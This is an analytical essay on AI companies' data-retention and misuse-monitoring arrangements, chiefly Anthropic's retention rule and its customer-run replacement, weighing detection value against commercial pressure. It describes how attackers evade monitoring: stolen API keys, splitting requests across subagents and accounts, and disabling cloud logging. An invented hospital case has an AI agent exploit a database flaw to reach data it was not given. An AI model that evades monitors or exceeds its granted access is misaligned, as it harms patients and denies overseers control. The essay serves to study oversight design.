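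Anthropic gave far more detail in the threat report it released on September 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and fraud to surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic describes them as its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse, so they can't show how common any kind of misuse is.

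Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha ran GTG-10007, Anthropic's label for the operation against roughly fifty organisations. Two of them were undergraduates. Their targets included schools, hospitals, banks and government agencies. They took bulk student data from an education-technology company and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. In one workstream, they used Claude to look for flaws in security products, while in others they carried out intrusions or built malware. Thirteen agents collected public military and government documents on a schedule, without supervision.

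A request to analyse a piece of software could come from any security researcher, but it looks more suspicious beside a list of foreign ministries, which is a reason to view this operation as a whole. However, the group also saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could pick up where the last had stopped. If the software loaded those notes into the prompt, a single request might have contained a good part of the campaign's history, which would help a filter with no memory. Coding agents routinely send earlier steps back to the model, so checks of single requests may work better against agents than one would expect from the argument that attackers can split their work into harmless-looking fragments. Attackers could respond by giving each subagent only what it needs, and GTG-10007's lead agents did divide the work among many subagents.

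The cases involving stolen keys are better evidence for storing conversations for a long time. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks. They broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity company with it, among other things. The hacktivist ran his campaign on stolen keys for a month.

All the hacking cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, to which the June rule has never applied. Anthropic therefore caught them under its older terms, which let it store the conversations of customers without ZDR, and those stored conversations may have helped a great deal. But Anthropic's descriptions of these operations focus on what the attackers did, and don't establish which operations it would have missed without the stored text or how many attackers came in through a ZDR customer's account.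 Attacks on ZDR customers that set off no classifier would matter most to the argument, but Anthropic was also least likely to discover them.

### What separated the most dangerous accounts

A larger set of cases suggests what monitoring should look for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings of the attacker, Claude's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible damage.

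The usual signs of a dangerous attacker were poor predictors of an account's score. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. Whether someone used the chat window, the API or a coding tool made no measurable difference. The strongest marker was lateral movement, or going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Only 54 accounts used Claude for this, while 560 used it to develop malware. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

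Part of that gap may come from the scoring method. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities they weight most heavily, so it is not surprising that accounts with it scored higher.

A request for help moving through somebody else's network is fairly suspicious on its own, so a classifier can catch it as it arrives, without stored conversations. But Guru and colleagues expect such techniques to become ordinary among attackers, and think the way an attacker chains them together will then matter more. The group behind a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts had used. It stood out because its agent carried out most stages of the attack by itself, a pattern across many requests that is hard to see in any one of them.

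The study also offers some unintended support for keeping less than the full text. Guru and colleagues matched techniques to summaries they wrote of each account's activity, rather than to raw conversations, and still got 13,873 observations. A monitoring system could perhaps do the same and keep a dated list of techniques. But Anthropic wrote these summaries about accounts it had already investigated and banned, so it knew what was important. A system that summarised every customer's activity would have to decide what to record without knowing that.

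Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain some of the increase. The sample contains no innocent accounts, so it can't show how often a security company's legitimate work would match the same patterns.

### Why Anthropic found no hacking on Fable

In the September report, Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. One case of illicit distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model, did involve a Mythos-class model.

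A supporter of the June rule can read this as success, because attackers knew Anthropic would keep their conversations for a month and Fable's classifiers hindered those who tried anyway. An opponent can reply that the company took away ZDR to stop a kind of misuse it then failed to find, while catching attackers on its other models without the rule.

The absence of Fable cases supports neither reading, because there was so little opportunity for them. Fable 5 came out late in the period and was offline for half of June, so it was available for only about nine weeks of the nine months. thezvi describes its adoption as relatively low. Suppose the report described 20 hacking cases spread evenly over the nine months, and one attacker in twenty would have chosen Fable when it was available. The expected number of Fable cases would then be about 0.24, and Anthropic would find none about four times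 out of five, whatever its retention rules.

Attackers also had less reason to choose Fable 5. Anthropic reports that it scores about the same as the older Opus 4.8 in areas where its classifiers step in, so someone who wanted help with an attack could get about as much from Opus directly. The less restricted Mythos was open only to approved partners.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out, in its discussion of the 832 accounts, that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other suppliers to avoid its monitoring. If the June rule drove such attackers away, it protected Anthropic's customers from some attacks but did less for everyone else.

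The one reported case on a Mythos-class model was distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Nearly every request may look innocent. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model improves on high-risk tasks. Monitoring across requests is therefore very well suited to catching such attacks. It is less clear whether that monitoring needs the text of the conversations, since the volume of requests alone reveals a lot.

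### One day or thirty

Even if monitoring needs the text, it may not need a month of it. The incidents Anthropic has described varied widely in length. The table shows how much of the text would have been left if Anthropic had discovered each one on its last day. It includes an incident from April 2026 in which contractors at data-labelling companies got hold of an API key and could access Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, for about two weeks.

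| Incident | How long it lasted | Left with one day's storage | Left with 30 days' storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a business software company | Hours | All | All |
| Theft of login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers | About 34 hours | Most | All |
| Attacks on about 30 AI companies | About four days | Last quarter | All |
| Contractors' access to Mythos Preview | About two weeks | Last day | All |
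| ShinyHunters suspects' use of a stolen key | About three weeks | Last day | All |
| Hacktivist's campaign on stolen keys | A month | Last day | Nearly all |
| Contractors' traffic without biology classifiers | Eleven months | Last day | About a tenth |

Thirty days looks sensible if the aim is to reconstruct what happened. After the contractors' incident, for instance, Anthropic reviewed the logs to judge whether anyone had misused the model for biology, and one day of logs would have been little help. For detection, the length of a campaign doesn't show how much history a classifier needs, because an attack that lasted a month may have been recognisable on its second day. A long window doesn't help against the fastest attacks unless the software checks it often. One group went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud account in about three hours.

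A longer window also produces more false alarms if the threshold stays the same. Suppose a rule flags any account with twenty suspicious requests in storage. A network administrator who sends one a day would never trigger it if requests were stored for one day, but would trigger it every month if they were stored for thirty. Raising the threshold enough to avoid flagging the administrator would also miss an attacker who sends one a day.

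Neither the threat report's account of the hacking cases nor the banned-accounts study includes a false-alarm rate. The separate system Anthropic uses to monitor its models inside the company gives some idea of how hard it is to remove false alarms without losing real ones. One stage flags possible trouble, and a second discards false alarms. thezvi reports that the second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the genuine alarms. Researchers then review about fifty cases a week. A company with millions of customers' conversations to check would be under more pressure to filter aggressively.

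Anthropic could test much of this with records it already has. It could replay activity from banned accounts, mixed with activity from ordinary customers who agree to take part, and compare what its classifiers catch using scores alone, a day of text, a week of text and a month of text. If the classifiers caught nearly as many attackers with a week of text as with a month, customers could store less than a quarter as much.

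## Who should read the warnings and act on them?

Even with a very accurate monitoring system, someone has to read the flagged conversation, decide whether it was an attack, and then cancel a key, close an account or take no action. Anthropic's approved reviewers do this under the June rule, and the customer's own staff do it under EFS with fully automated review. Under PSP the customer also investigates, but OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and may act on that information alone.

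| Arrangement | Who may read flagged text | What the AI company learns | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| June rule, on Anthropic's own platform | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The flagged conversations | Anthropic or the customer |
| Fable on Amazon Bedrock, ordinary terms | AWS staff | AWS shares no stored text with it | AWS or the customer |
| Fable on Google Cloud, ordinary terms | Authorised Google staff | Fable 5 customers must share their data with Anthropic | Google or the customer |
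| EFS with fully automated review | The customer's staff | Unclear, apart from what the customer reports | The customer; Anthropic at least on other evidence |
| PSP | The customer's staff | Type and severity | OpenAI or the customer |

Cloud companies' penalties can affect more than a customer's access to Claude. Google Cloud may ask a customer to explain flagged prompts, and if the behaviour continues or is severe, it may end the customer's access to its AI platform or to Google Cloud services.

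### What Anthropic learns from a Safety Case

Anthropic has not made clear whether it receives a copy of a Safety Case, the alert that EFS creates. In September it wrote that flags go directly to customers "and their people take it from there". Neither that statement nor its page on Covered Models mentions a signal to Anthropic, a deadline for a reply or a duty to report what the customer finds. Pogorelec explains how security teams collect the cases but not whether Anthropic also sees them.

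Abdullahi writes that customers report back to Anthropic, which might be a contractual duty or only an option. In a statement that Anthropic published, one customer welcomed having control of "what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected", which sounds more like an option. Anthropic may specify which it is in its contracts with EFS customers, and a buyer should ask.

Amazon's general rules for Bedrock come closest to a published duty to respond. If abuse detection finds a possible violation, AWS may email the address on the customer's account to ask about it, and may suspend customers who don't reply. In a large company, that address can easily belong to a purchasing employee who has since left. AWS doesn't specify whether it will send such questions about Safety Cases.

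Anthropic retains the results of its real-time classifiers under ZDR, so it can still enforce its Usage Policy against an account that repeatedly triggers them, even with no stored conversation. For interim ZDR, Anthropic explicitly states that the policy, the classifiers and its enforcement systems apply to all traffic. It doesn't say this as explicitly for EFS, but EFS adds monitoring to the older checks, so Anthropic almost certainly keeps these powers.

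They are weakest against an attack made up of harmless-looking requests, the kind of attack EFS is supposed to catch. Anthropic may have nothing to act on if it receives no Safety Case and the customer reports nothing.

How much this matters depends on who is misusing the model. The four cases below are invented illustrations.

### A thief with a bank's key

A thief finds a bank's API key in a public code repository and spends a weekend using it to look for weaknesses in a hotel chain's booking system.

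Under EFS, the bank gets the alert. Its analyst can look up which program owns the key, see that the requests came from an address the program never uses, and cancel the key within minutes. The bank has good reason to do this, because the thief is running up its bill and may attack the bank's systems next.

The hotel chain is less well protected. Once the bank has cancelled the key, it gains little by phoning the hotel, and its lawyers may advise against a call that would amount to admitting it lost the key. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could read the hotel's name in the conversation and warn the hotel. But the reviewer would be slower to recognise the theft and would probably have to ask the bank, because a bank might have hired a security firm to test a hotel it was about to buy.

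PSP sends the bank the full alert and notifies OpenAI that something serious involving hacking is going on. If nobody at the bank is working on Sunday, OpenAI could suspend the account. That would stop the thief, but it might also stop the bank's loan software from working on Monday morning.

The bank's advantage shrinks if the thief has also broken into its cloud account. KodeKloud's *Securing Amazon Bedrock and SageMaker Endpoints* describes an attack that researchers at the security company Sysdig observed in November 2025. The attacker started with credentials left in a public storage folder, explored the victim's Bedrock service, turned off the logging of model calls and gained full administrator rights, all in under ten minutes. A customer's EFS records and alerts may be stored in a similar account, where an intruder with the same rights might delete a Safety Case before anyone opened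 it or revoke the monitoring software's permission to read the files. The bank can reduce the danger by copying each case straight to a separate security system. A sudden loss of access would also warn whoever operates the monitoring, if they look for it.

### An employee who writes ransomware in the evenings

Now suppose the culprit is a network administrator at a shipping company, who uses the firm's account to write ransomware and sell it.

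An Anthropic reviewer could read what the administrator was doing, but might see only the company's key and not his name. The company can find out who was logged in, ask his manager whether any project explains the work, suspend him and keep his laptop as evidence. EFS therefore sends the alert to the company, which can do the most about it, provided that the administrator isn't on the team that reads it. A sensible firm would send each case to at least one person outside the department concerned.

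The shipping company wants him to stop, but it may also want to keep the affair quiet. If it dismisses him without explanation, it avoids awkward questions from customers and insurers. He then keeps his code and opens an account somewhere else. The company has no further interest in him once he leaves, but Anthropic could look for him among its other customers if it knew about him.

If an employee broke into a rival's price list and his manager found the prices useful, the alert would go to people who had gained from the misuse. Outside review has a clear advantage in this case because Anthropic doesn't benefit from the stolen prices, though it has its own reason to go easy on a large customer. OpenAI's limited signal would also help, because the threat of suspension gives the customer a reason to explain itself.

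Suspending a whole company for one person's conduct is a blunt response, and Google has introduced a more targeted one for its own models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced on 11 November that companies building apps on Gemini or its video model Veo can attach an anonymised label for each end user. Google can then trace a violation to one user and is less likely to penalise the entire project. The label would help if the administrator used a company app that added it automatically. It would do little against the bank's thief, because someone sending requests directly with a stolen key can write any label.

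### A company that exists to misuse the model

Customer review is least effective when the customer is the attacker. For example, criminals could register a security consultancy, give it a website and a few real clients, and obtain EFS.

If the customer is a criminal group, even perfect monitoring sends the Safety Case to the criminals themselves. They won't report themselves, and they learn from the alert that they need to change their methods, perhaps by spreading their requests more thinly. Under the June rule, an outsider could read the text and Anthropic could ban the group. Under PSP, the group would also receive the alert, but OpenAI would know its category and severity and could shut the account. The group could appeal with a forged contract and carefully chosen transcripts, but it would have to persuade someone.

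EFS relies on keeping such companies out. Anthropic confirms an organisation's eligibility before granting access, which should be easier for a well-known bank than for a new consultancy. Fraudsters also have more reason than most to seek an arrangement without outside reviewers, so they may be more common among applicants than among Anthropic's customers generally.

Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is a front, and the check rejects 95% of fronts and 10% of genuine companies. Of every 1,000 applicants, Anthropic would admit about 899 genuine companies and, on average, 0.05 fronts, or one front for every 18,000 or so genuine companies. The chance of having at least one front among 1,000 EFS customers would be about 5%, but among 100,000 customers Anthropic should expect five or six. So the check might be good enough while EFS is small and become inadequate as it grows, especially since one well-organised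 front could do a lot of damage.

For a restricted version of Gemini that allows more hacking-related work, Google by default exempts companies with a Cloud Master Agreement from human review of the abuse logs. Its staff may still read flagged prompts from companies on its online terms. Google Cloud doesn't give a reason, but a front company would presumably find it easier to accept online terms than to obtain a master agreement. Anthropic could make a similar distinction within EFS, letting new or little-known companies have their own storage while keeping outside review of them.

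### An agent that exceeds its instructions

In the last case nobody intends any harm. A hospital asks an AI agent to reconcile two appointment lists. The agent can't open one of the databases, so it exploits a flaw in the database software to get in, then finishes the task.

The hospital needs to know at once, because only its staff can shut the agent down, repair the flaw and work out which patients' records it opened. EFS works well for the hospital here. But only Anthropic can change how the model behaves, and it may never hear about the incident. The hospital has some reason not to report it, since that could lead to an inquiry into how it handled patient data. The engineer who set up the agent may also feel that it did what he asked.

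Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could learn about the incident directly and check whether agents at other hospitals had done the same. But Anthropic would then be the one with a reason to stay silent, since the fault is in its own product. Sending the alert to the hospital removes that conflict and gives the hospital evidence it can use to complain.

Under PSP, OpenAI would learn the category and severity of what happened, but its engineers would need the transcript to find out why. The hospital would have to remove the patients' details before sharing the transcript. Dealing with this case fully therefore requires both the hospital and OpenAI.

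### What customers know about their own traffic

The best reason for customers to review the warnings is that they have facts that aren't in the conversations. In the earlier example of 100 attackers and 10,000 legitimate security workers whose requests look the same, a flagged user had only a 1% chance of being an attacker. Suppose each flag went to the user's employer, who could check whether the server's owner had agreed to the test, which Anthropic's reviewers couldn't learn from the conversation. If employers correctly cleared 99% of the security workers, about 100 innocent people would remain under suspicion along with the 100 attackers, and the chance that a remaining suspect was an attacker would rise to about 50%.

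The calculation assumes that employers don't clear any attackers. This is plausible for stolen keys, less plausible for the shipping company's manager, and false for the criminals' consultancy.

In regulated industries, customers' own reviewers also have the clearance to read privileged or market-sensitive text, which an outsider would lack.

Anthropic already suggests that companies building on its API set up an internal system of human review, and it advises them to warn, throttle or suspend users who repeatedly break its rules. These measures supplement Anthropic's own enforcement, whereas under fully automated EFS no Anthropic employee reads the flagged text.

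### Staffing the alert queue

A security chief who adopts EFS becomes responsible for handling its alerts. As Help Net Security puts it, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". How hard that is depends on how many alerts there are and how many are false, and Anthropic has published neither figure.

Suppose the software flags one user in 1,000 each month, and one flag in 20 is real misuse. A bank with 20,000 users would get 20 cases a month, about one of them real. Reviewing all 20 at 45 minutes each would take 15 hours, which most banks could manage. Agents that run all night could add many more cases, since the number of staff doesn't limit how much work agents do.

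A law firm with 200 users would get a case every five months and a real one about every eight years. The workload is trivial, but the firm's IT manager might never see a real case, and if one came, he could understandably dismiss it as another false alarm. A reviewer who served 1,000 such firms would see about 120 real cases a year and learn what they look like. This is an argument for shared review, either by Anthropic or by a security contractor that the firms choose.

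The customers' skills vary too. KodeKloud cites a 2025 report by the security company Tenable in which 14% of Bedrock users had at least one AI training folder without Amazon's block on public access. This is only weak evidence about EFS customers, because a folder without the block isn't necessarily public and the large banks that helped to design EFS probably have better controls than most. But it suggests that some companies would struggle to protect a month of conversations, let alone investigate them.

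Analysts also don't know exactly what the software flags as dangerous. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, neither company has disclosed its specific criteria. Some secrecy is justified because attackers would use the criteria to avoid detection. But a bank can't easily tell its regulator that the monitoring is adequate if it doesn't know what the monitoring looks for.

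Nobody at Anthropic or the bank is likely to read an alert, open the transcripts and reach a decision in the ten minutes that Sysdig's attacker needed. To respond faster, the bank could have its security system automatically suspend a key whenever a severe Safety Case arrives, but false alarms would occasionally stop legitimate software.

### Attackers who use several customers' accounts

Each customer can see only its own traffic. In the earlier calculation, 20 suspicious requests through one account raised the probability of an attacker from 0.001% to 91%. If a thief has keys from ten companies and sends two requests through each, each company would calculate a probability of about 0.004% and have no reason to investigate. Somebody who could see all ten accounts and noticed that the requests concerned the same target would still calculate 91%.

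Anthropic had this sort of comparison in mind when it said that data must be correlated "across time and accounts". But a large company has many accounts of its own, and Anthropic hasn't explained whether EFS compares accounts that belong to different companies. In principle, it could if it reads all their records. However, Cognition, which sells coding agents, said in its statement for Anthropic that under EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side". If that applies to every customer, the software would have little data to match between companies.

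The June rule no longer gives Anthropic a complete view either. AWS now keeps the records of Bedrock customers and doesn't pass them on, so a thief who used five keys on Bedrock and five on Anthropic's own platform would leave half the evidence with each company.

Customers could make up for some of this by warning one another, as banks already do about other kinds of attack. But the thief's ten victims wouldn't notice anything at 0.004%, so they would have no warnings to share.

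If the software can compare companies, a modest change to EFS would help after an alert. Anthropic could receive the type and severity of each Safety Case, as OpenAI does under PSP. It could also require the customer to answer serious ones within a few days by choosing from a short list: stolen key, employee misuse, agent error, authorised work or false alarm. None of this would disclose a conversation. A dishonest company could still choose "authorised work" every time, but Anthropic would have its answers on record and could ask for proof after the third or fourth.

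## Did customers and competition override a safety measure?

In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, which Axios quotes, Anthropic expected the June rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It still called the rule essential. Eighteen days later, it announced EFS and interim ZDR for eligible customers.

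Anthropic had also counted the rule in its own favour. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the Risk Report includes the retention policy among the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier of AI development. As he summarises the argument, the company's safeguards and good example should help make up for its part in advancing the technology. If the rule was evidence that Anthropic will accept disadvantages for the sake of safety, its readiness to relax the rule also bears on that claim.

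It-daily's *Anthropic Allows Enterprise Customers Own Storage of AI Data* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic admitted in internal documents that the rule was unpopular and a business risk. Anthropic had published much the same thing in the Risk Report, as a forecast.

### The case that commercial pressure won

On 15 August, the security blogger at ai.rud.is wrote that Anthropic was putting its own ability to detect attacks ahead of its customers' preference for zero data retention (ZDR). The blogger expected highly regulated organisations to start leaving. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, predicted that revenue would force a change. On 19 August, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, gave those organisations an alternative when it announced that it intended to keep selling its frontier models under ZDR.

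News that Anthropic planned to change the rule came out the next day. Sophia covered it for Reuters, relying on an unnamed source, and credited Bloomberg with the story.

Anthropic had a lot to lose if business customers left. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the company gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would want to know whether banks and hospitals could buy its best product. it-daily reports that companies were examining their AI spending more closely and some were moving from Anthropic and OpenAI to cheaper products.

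Anthropic also presented the change partly as a product improvement. In the Fable 5.1 launch announcement, quoted by CX Today, it described steps to address customers' feedback "on price, data retention, and safeguards". Axios reports that the same release included a 75% cut in the charge for text the model had already processed, and suggests that answering customers' concerns this way could become the new approach to releasing models.

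The alternative went to the customers with the most bargaining power. PYMNTS notes that the June policy still applied to non-enterprise subscribers. This is weaker evidence that bargaining power mattered than it looks, because consumers never had zero data retention, so they lost nothing in June. But a small business with strict confidentiality duties had much the same objection as a bank and less chance of getting Anthropic to act on it.

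It is hard to say how much business Anthropic lost because of the rule. According to Mowshowitz, relatively few people had adopted Fable 5 by August, but its price, cautious filters and weeks offline may explain that just as well as the retention rule does. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a figure for lost sales.

### The case that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard

The retention project began as safety work. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic says that staff sent its leadership a report on 29 March about how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. On 5 May it described "a major project" to change retention for certain future models "from a safety point of view". It chose not to set a public deadline, saying other internal processes would keep the project moving.

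Work on an alternative also began well before OpenAI's announcement. Sophia's source said that the changes had been in the works for months and that Anthropic was coordinating with over 100 customers, including Salesforce. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours with customers on the changes, according to PYMNTS. Help Net Security writes that eight members of the bank-security group spent months on the design.

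Two Anthropic employees responded publicly to Bloomberg's story. Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code, confirmed the plan, according to it-daily. Sholto Douglas, a member of the technical staff, wrote on X that customers would own the infrastructure and Anthropic would supply the automated monitoring, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the same conclusion. He also said unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour". That is a reason to store records, though the period he described is much shorter than 30 days.

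These accounts come from Anthropic, its customers and an unnamed source, and all the named people had a reason to describe the change as carefully designed. The accounts are still believable because eight bank-security chiefs and several large companies publicly backed the work, and Anthropic could not have agreed on such a design with them in the 13 days between OpenAI's announcement and its own.

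EFS also kept the monitoring that Anthropic had called essential, and many customers wanted it for their own AI agents. One professional services firm, which gained a more capable model along with the monitoring, told Anthropic that the safeguards let it use AI in regulated parts of its business where it previously couldn't.

Anthropic was already trying to rely less on human reviewers. Its roadmap includes the goal of building a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates attacks "with minimal or no human involvement", at first for only some products. The roadmap's list of updates since April doesn't show this goal being added, so it probably predates the June rule. Removing Anthropic's staff from the review of EFS customers' conversations was a concession to those customers, but it also fitted Anthropic's own plans.

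### What the dates can settle

OpenAI's announcement came too late to have influenced the design of EFS, but it could have affected when Anthropic announced EFS. Anthropic announced it on 1 September, 83 days before opening the beta on 23 November. Companies often announce products early when a rival has just announced something similar. But Anthropic also had another reason to announce EFS in September, because Fable 5.1 was ready and customers would ask about its retention terms.

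The dates fit customer pressure much better. Ten weeks passed between the release of Fable 5 and Sophia's report, so the "months" of work might all have come after customers saw the rule and complained. If the work began earlier, Anthropic knew before the launch that many customers would need something else. In either case, their objections shaped EFS.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Customers pushed Anthropic into changing the rule, and Anthropic changed it in a way that kept most of the monitoring. If Anthropic meant only that somebody had to keep the conversations when it called retention "essential" in August, EFS meets that condition. If it meant that Anthropic had to hold them and its staff had to be able to read them, it gave up something it had called essential.

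The roadmap doesn't help decide between these meanings. As of 19 October, its updates included a correction to a mistyped deadline for another project, but nothing about the September change to retention. Anthropic had removed the retention goal in May, so there was no entry to revise. Outsiders could see that the project started as a safety measure, but they had no public goal to judge the result against.

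### Twelve weeks without stored conversations

Interim ZDR is much harder to describe as a redesign. In its September announcement, Anthropic wrote that effective detection requires storing data, but waived the storage requirement for eligible customers "to make the transition smooth".

The exception was long compared with the rule. Before 1 September, Fable 5 had been available for about 65 days, all under the June rule. Customers who received interim ZDR on the day of the announcement could use Fable without stored records for 83 days before the beta opened. Where the permission runs to the end of December, as on Amazon Bedrock, the total is about 121 days. Anthropic also extended the exception to Fable 5.2 in November.

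Some protection remained:

| Protection | June rule | Interim ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers check each request | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic may keep conversations that the classifiers flag | Yes | Yes, under the ordinary ZDR exceptions |
| Software can compare the text of unflagged conversations | Yes, for 30 days | No |
| Anthropic decides whether the organisation is eligible | Not for Fable | Yes |

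The eligibility check makes it harder for criminals to get these terms through a front company. It does little against someone who steals a real bank's API key, because the bank will have passed the check. Yet in the announcement that exempted some enterprise customers from record storage, Anthropic cited the theft of enterprise customers' credentials to explain why it needed stored records.

Anthropic could have reasonably argued that the added risk was small. A bank that refused Fable could already use Opus 5 without having its conversations stored, so the exception added only the risk from Fable's greater abilities. For hacking and biology, a thief with the bank's key would have had to get past Fable's classifiers to gain much of that extra ability.

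But Anthropic didn't make this case when it announced the exception, and it gave no estimate of the risk. It could have required these customers to wait for EFS, as it had required them to accept the June rule or go without Fable over the summer. Granting the exception showed that it valued their access over those 12 weeks more than the extra detection. That may have been the right decision, but it is hard to reconcile with calling retention essential.

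There is no good evidence yet on whether attackers used the gap. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases only through August. A later report may find no such attacks on interim ZDR accounts, but that wouldn't be very reassuring, since Anthropic is least able to look for them there.

### When one company adopts a safeguard alone

Anthropic's warning about competitors who "do not follow" was about its business, but competitors also affect how much safety a rule like this produces. Suppose 100 companies want a very capable model and normally insist on ZDR. 40 would accept the terms of the June rule, and 90 would accept EFS. A thief steals a key from each company and tries one attack spread over many requests. Of the attacks each system can monitor, the June rule catches 80% and EFS catches 60%, because no outsider reads the EFS alerts.

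| | June rule | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that accept the terms | 40 | 90 |
| Attacks caught | 32 | 54 |
| Attacks missed, if the other companies use no comparable model | 8 | 36 |
| Attacks missed, if they use a rival's unmonitored model | 68 | 46 |

In this invented example, whether the stricter June rule is better or worse depends on what a rival sells. If the companies that refuse the rule have no comparable model available, it keeps a dangerous capability away from thieves who have stolen their keys. If a rival sells them an equally capable model that nobody monitors, the rule only moves 60 attacks to that model. Interim ZDR would do worse than EFS in either case, because it removes the comparison of stored conversations and leaves only the classifiers.

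OpenAI's PSP falls between the last two rows. OpenAI did not copy the June rule, but it adopted monitoring across requests, so customers who left Anthropic for PSP would still have faced some monitoring. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework under which the company publishes Risk Reports, says that risk governance should be "exportable". The June rule did not meet that standard in its original form. Monitoring in which the customer holds the records came closer, although it is unclear whether OpenAI drew on Anthropic's example or developed its approach independently.

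That framework also did little to protect the rule from commercial pressure. As ai.rud.is points out, hacking is not one of the framework's four threat models and has no threshold, even though it was an important reason for the retention decision. Anthropic could therefore relax the rule for hacking without crossing any threshold it had set in advance.

In a discussion of risk thresholds written before the September change, Mowshowitz accepts that a company may loosen a safety rule if it has good evidence, because a company that can never loosen its rules will avoid making strict ones. But he thinks the bar should be much higher than it is now, especially when a coming event puts the company under pressure, and that companies should accept "some actual costs" to honour commitments they now think are pointless. EFS could meet this bar if tests show that it catches nearly as much as the June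 rule did. Interim ZDR is harder to defend by that standard, because Anthropic offered convenience as the reason and published no new evidence. AI safety researchers seem to have published little other comment on the change.

Anthropic could have set a condition for exceptions in June. For example, it could have promised to allow ZDR on a Covered Model only after a test showed that its classifiers could catch a stated share of known attacks without using stored text. Customers would have known what an exception required, and outsiders could have checked whether the condition had been met.

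A law that applied to every AI company would remove much of the competitive problem. American AI companies already have to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so a customer who dislikes OpenAI's exception to zero data retention for this material can't avoid the reporting requirement by moving to another American company.

No law or industry standard seems to require AI companies to keep business customers' conversations to look for misuse. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, requiring companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. But those logs record how a system operated and need not contain every conversation, and the requirement doesn't cover general use of a model like Fable. An amendment has also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest,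 according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The delays Anthropic announced in November

Anthropic's behaviour in November is evidence that it does not always give way to commercial pressure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

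Both decisions could cost money, and Anthropic made them without waiting for its competitors. Axios reported that in August, when OpenAI paused some of its training work over safety concerns, Anthropic said it saw no need to do the same. By November Anthropic also had public shareholders. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) dates its share sale to 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's announcement. The decisions came too late to put the sale at risk, but a company that cared only about its share price would hardly have held back products so soon afterward.

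The November measures were easier to sustain than the June rule in one respect, because customers had less reason to fight them. When a release is delayed, a bank still has its existing model. Under the June rule, a bank that wanted the new model had to break promises to its own clients for as long as it used the model. Customers could also name the exact change they wanted made to the June rule.

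A willingness to make sacrifices doesn't guarantee much safety either. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Retention might well do more good than that if it catches attacks the classifiers miss.

The pause on releases also makes interim ZDR look riskier. Customers who used Fable under interim ZDR depended mainly on real-time misuse filters, and Amodei was now holding back new models until such filters improved. He did not say that the filters on existing models were inadequate, and Fable stayed on sale. Still, Anthropic had left interim ZDR in place for customers waiting for EFS, including everyone who used Claude through Microsoft Foundry.
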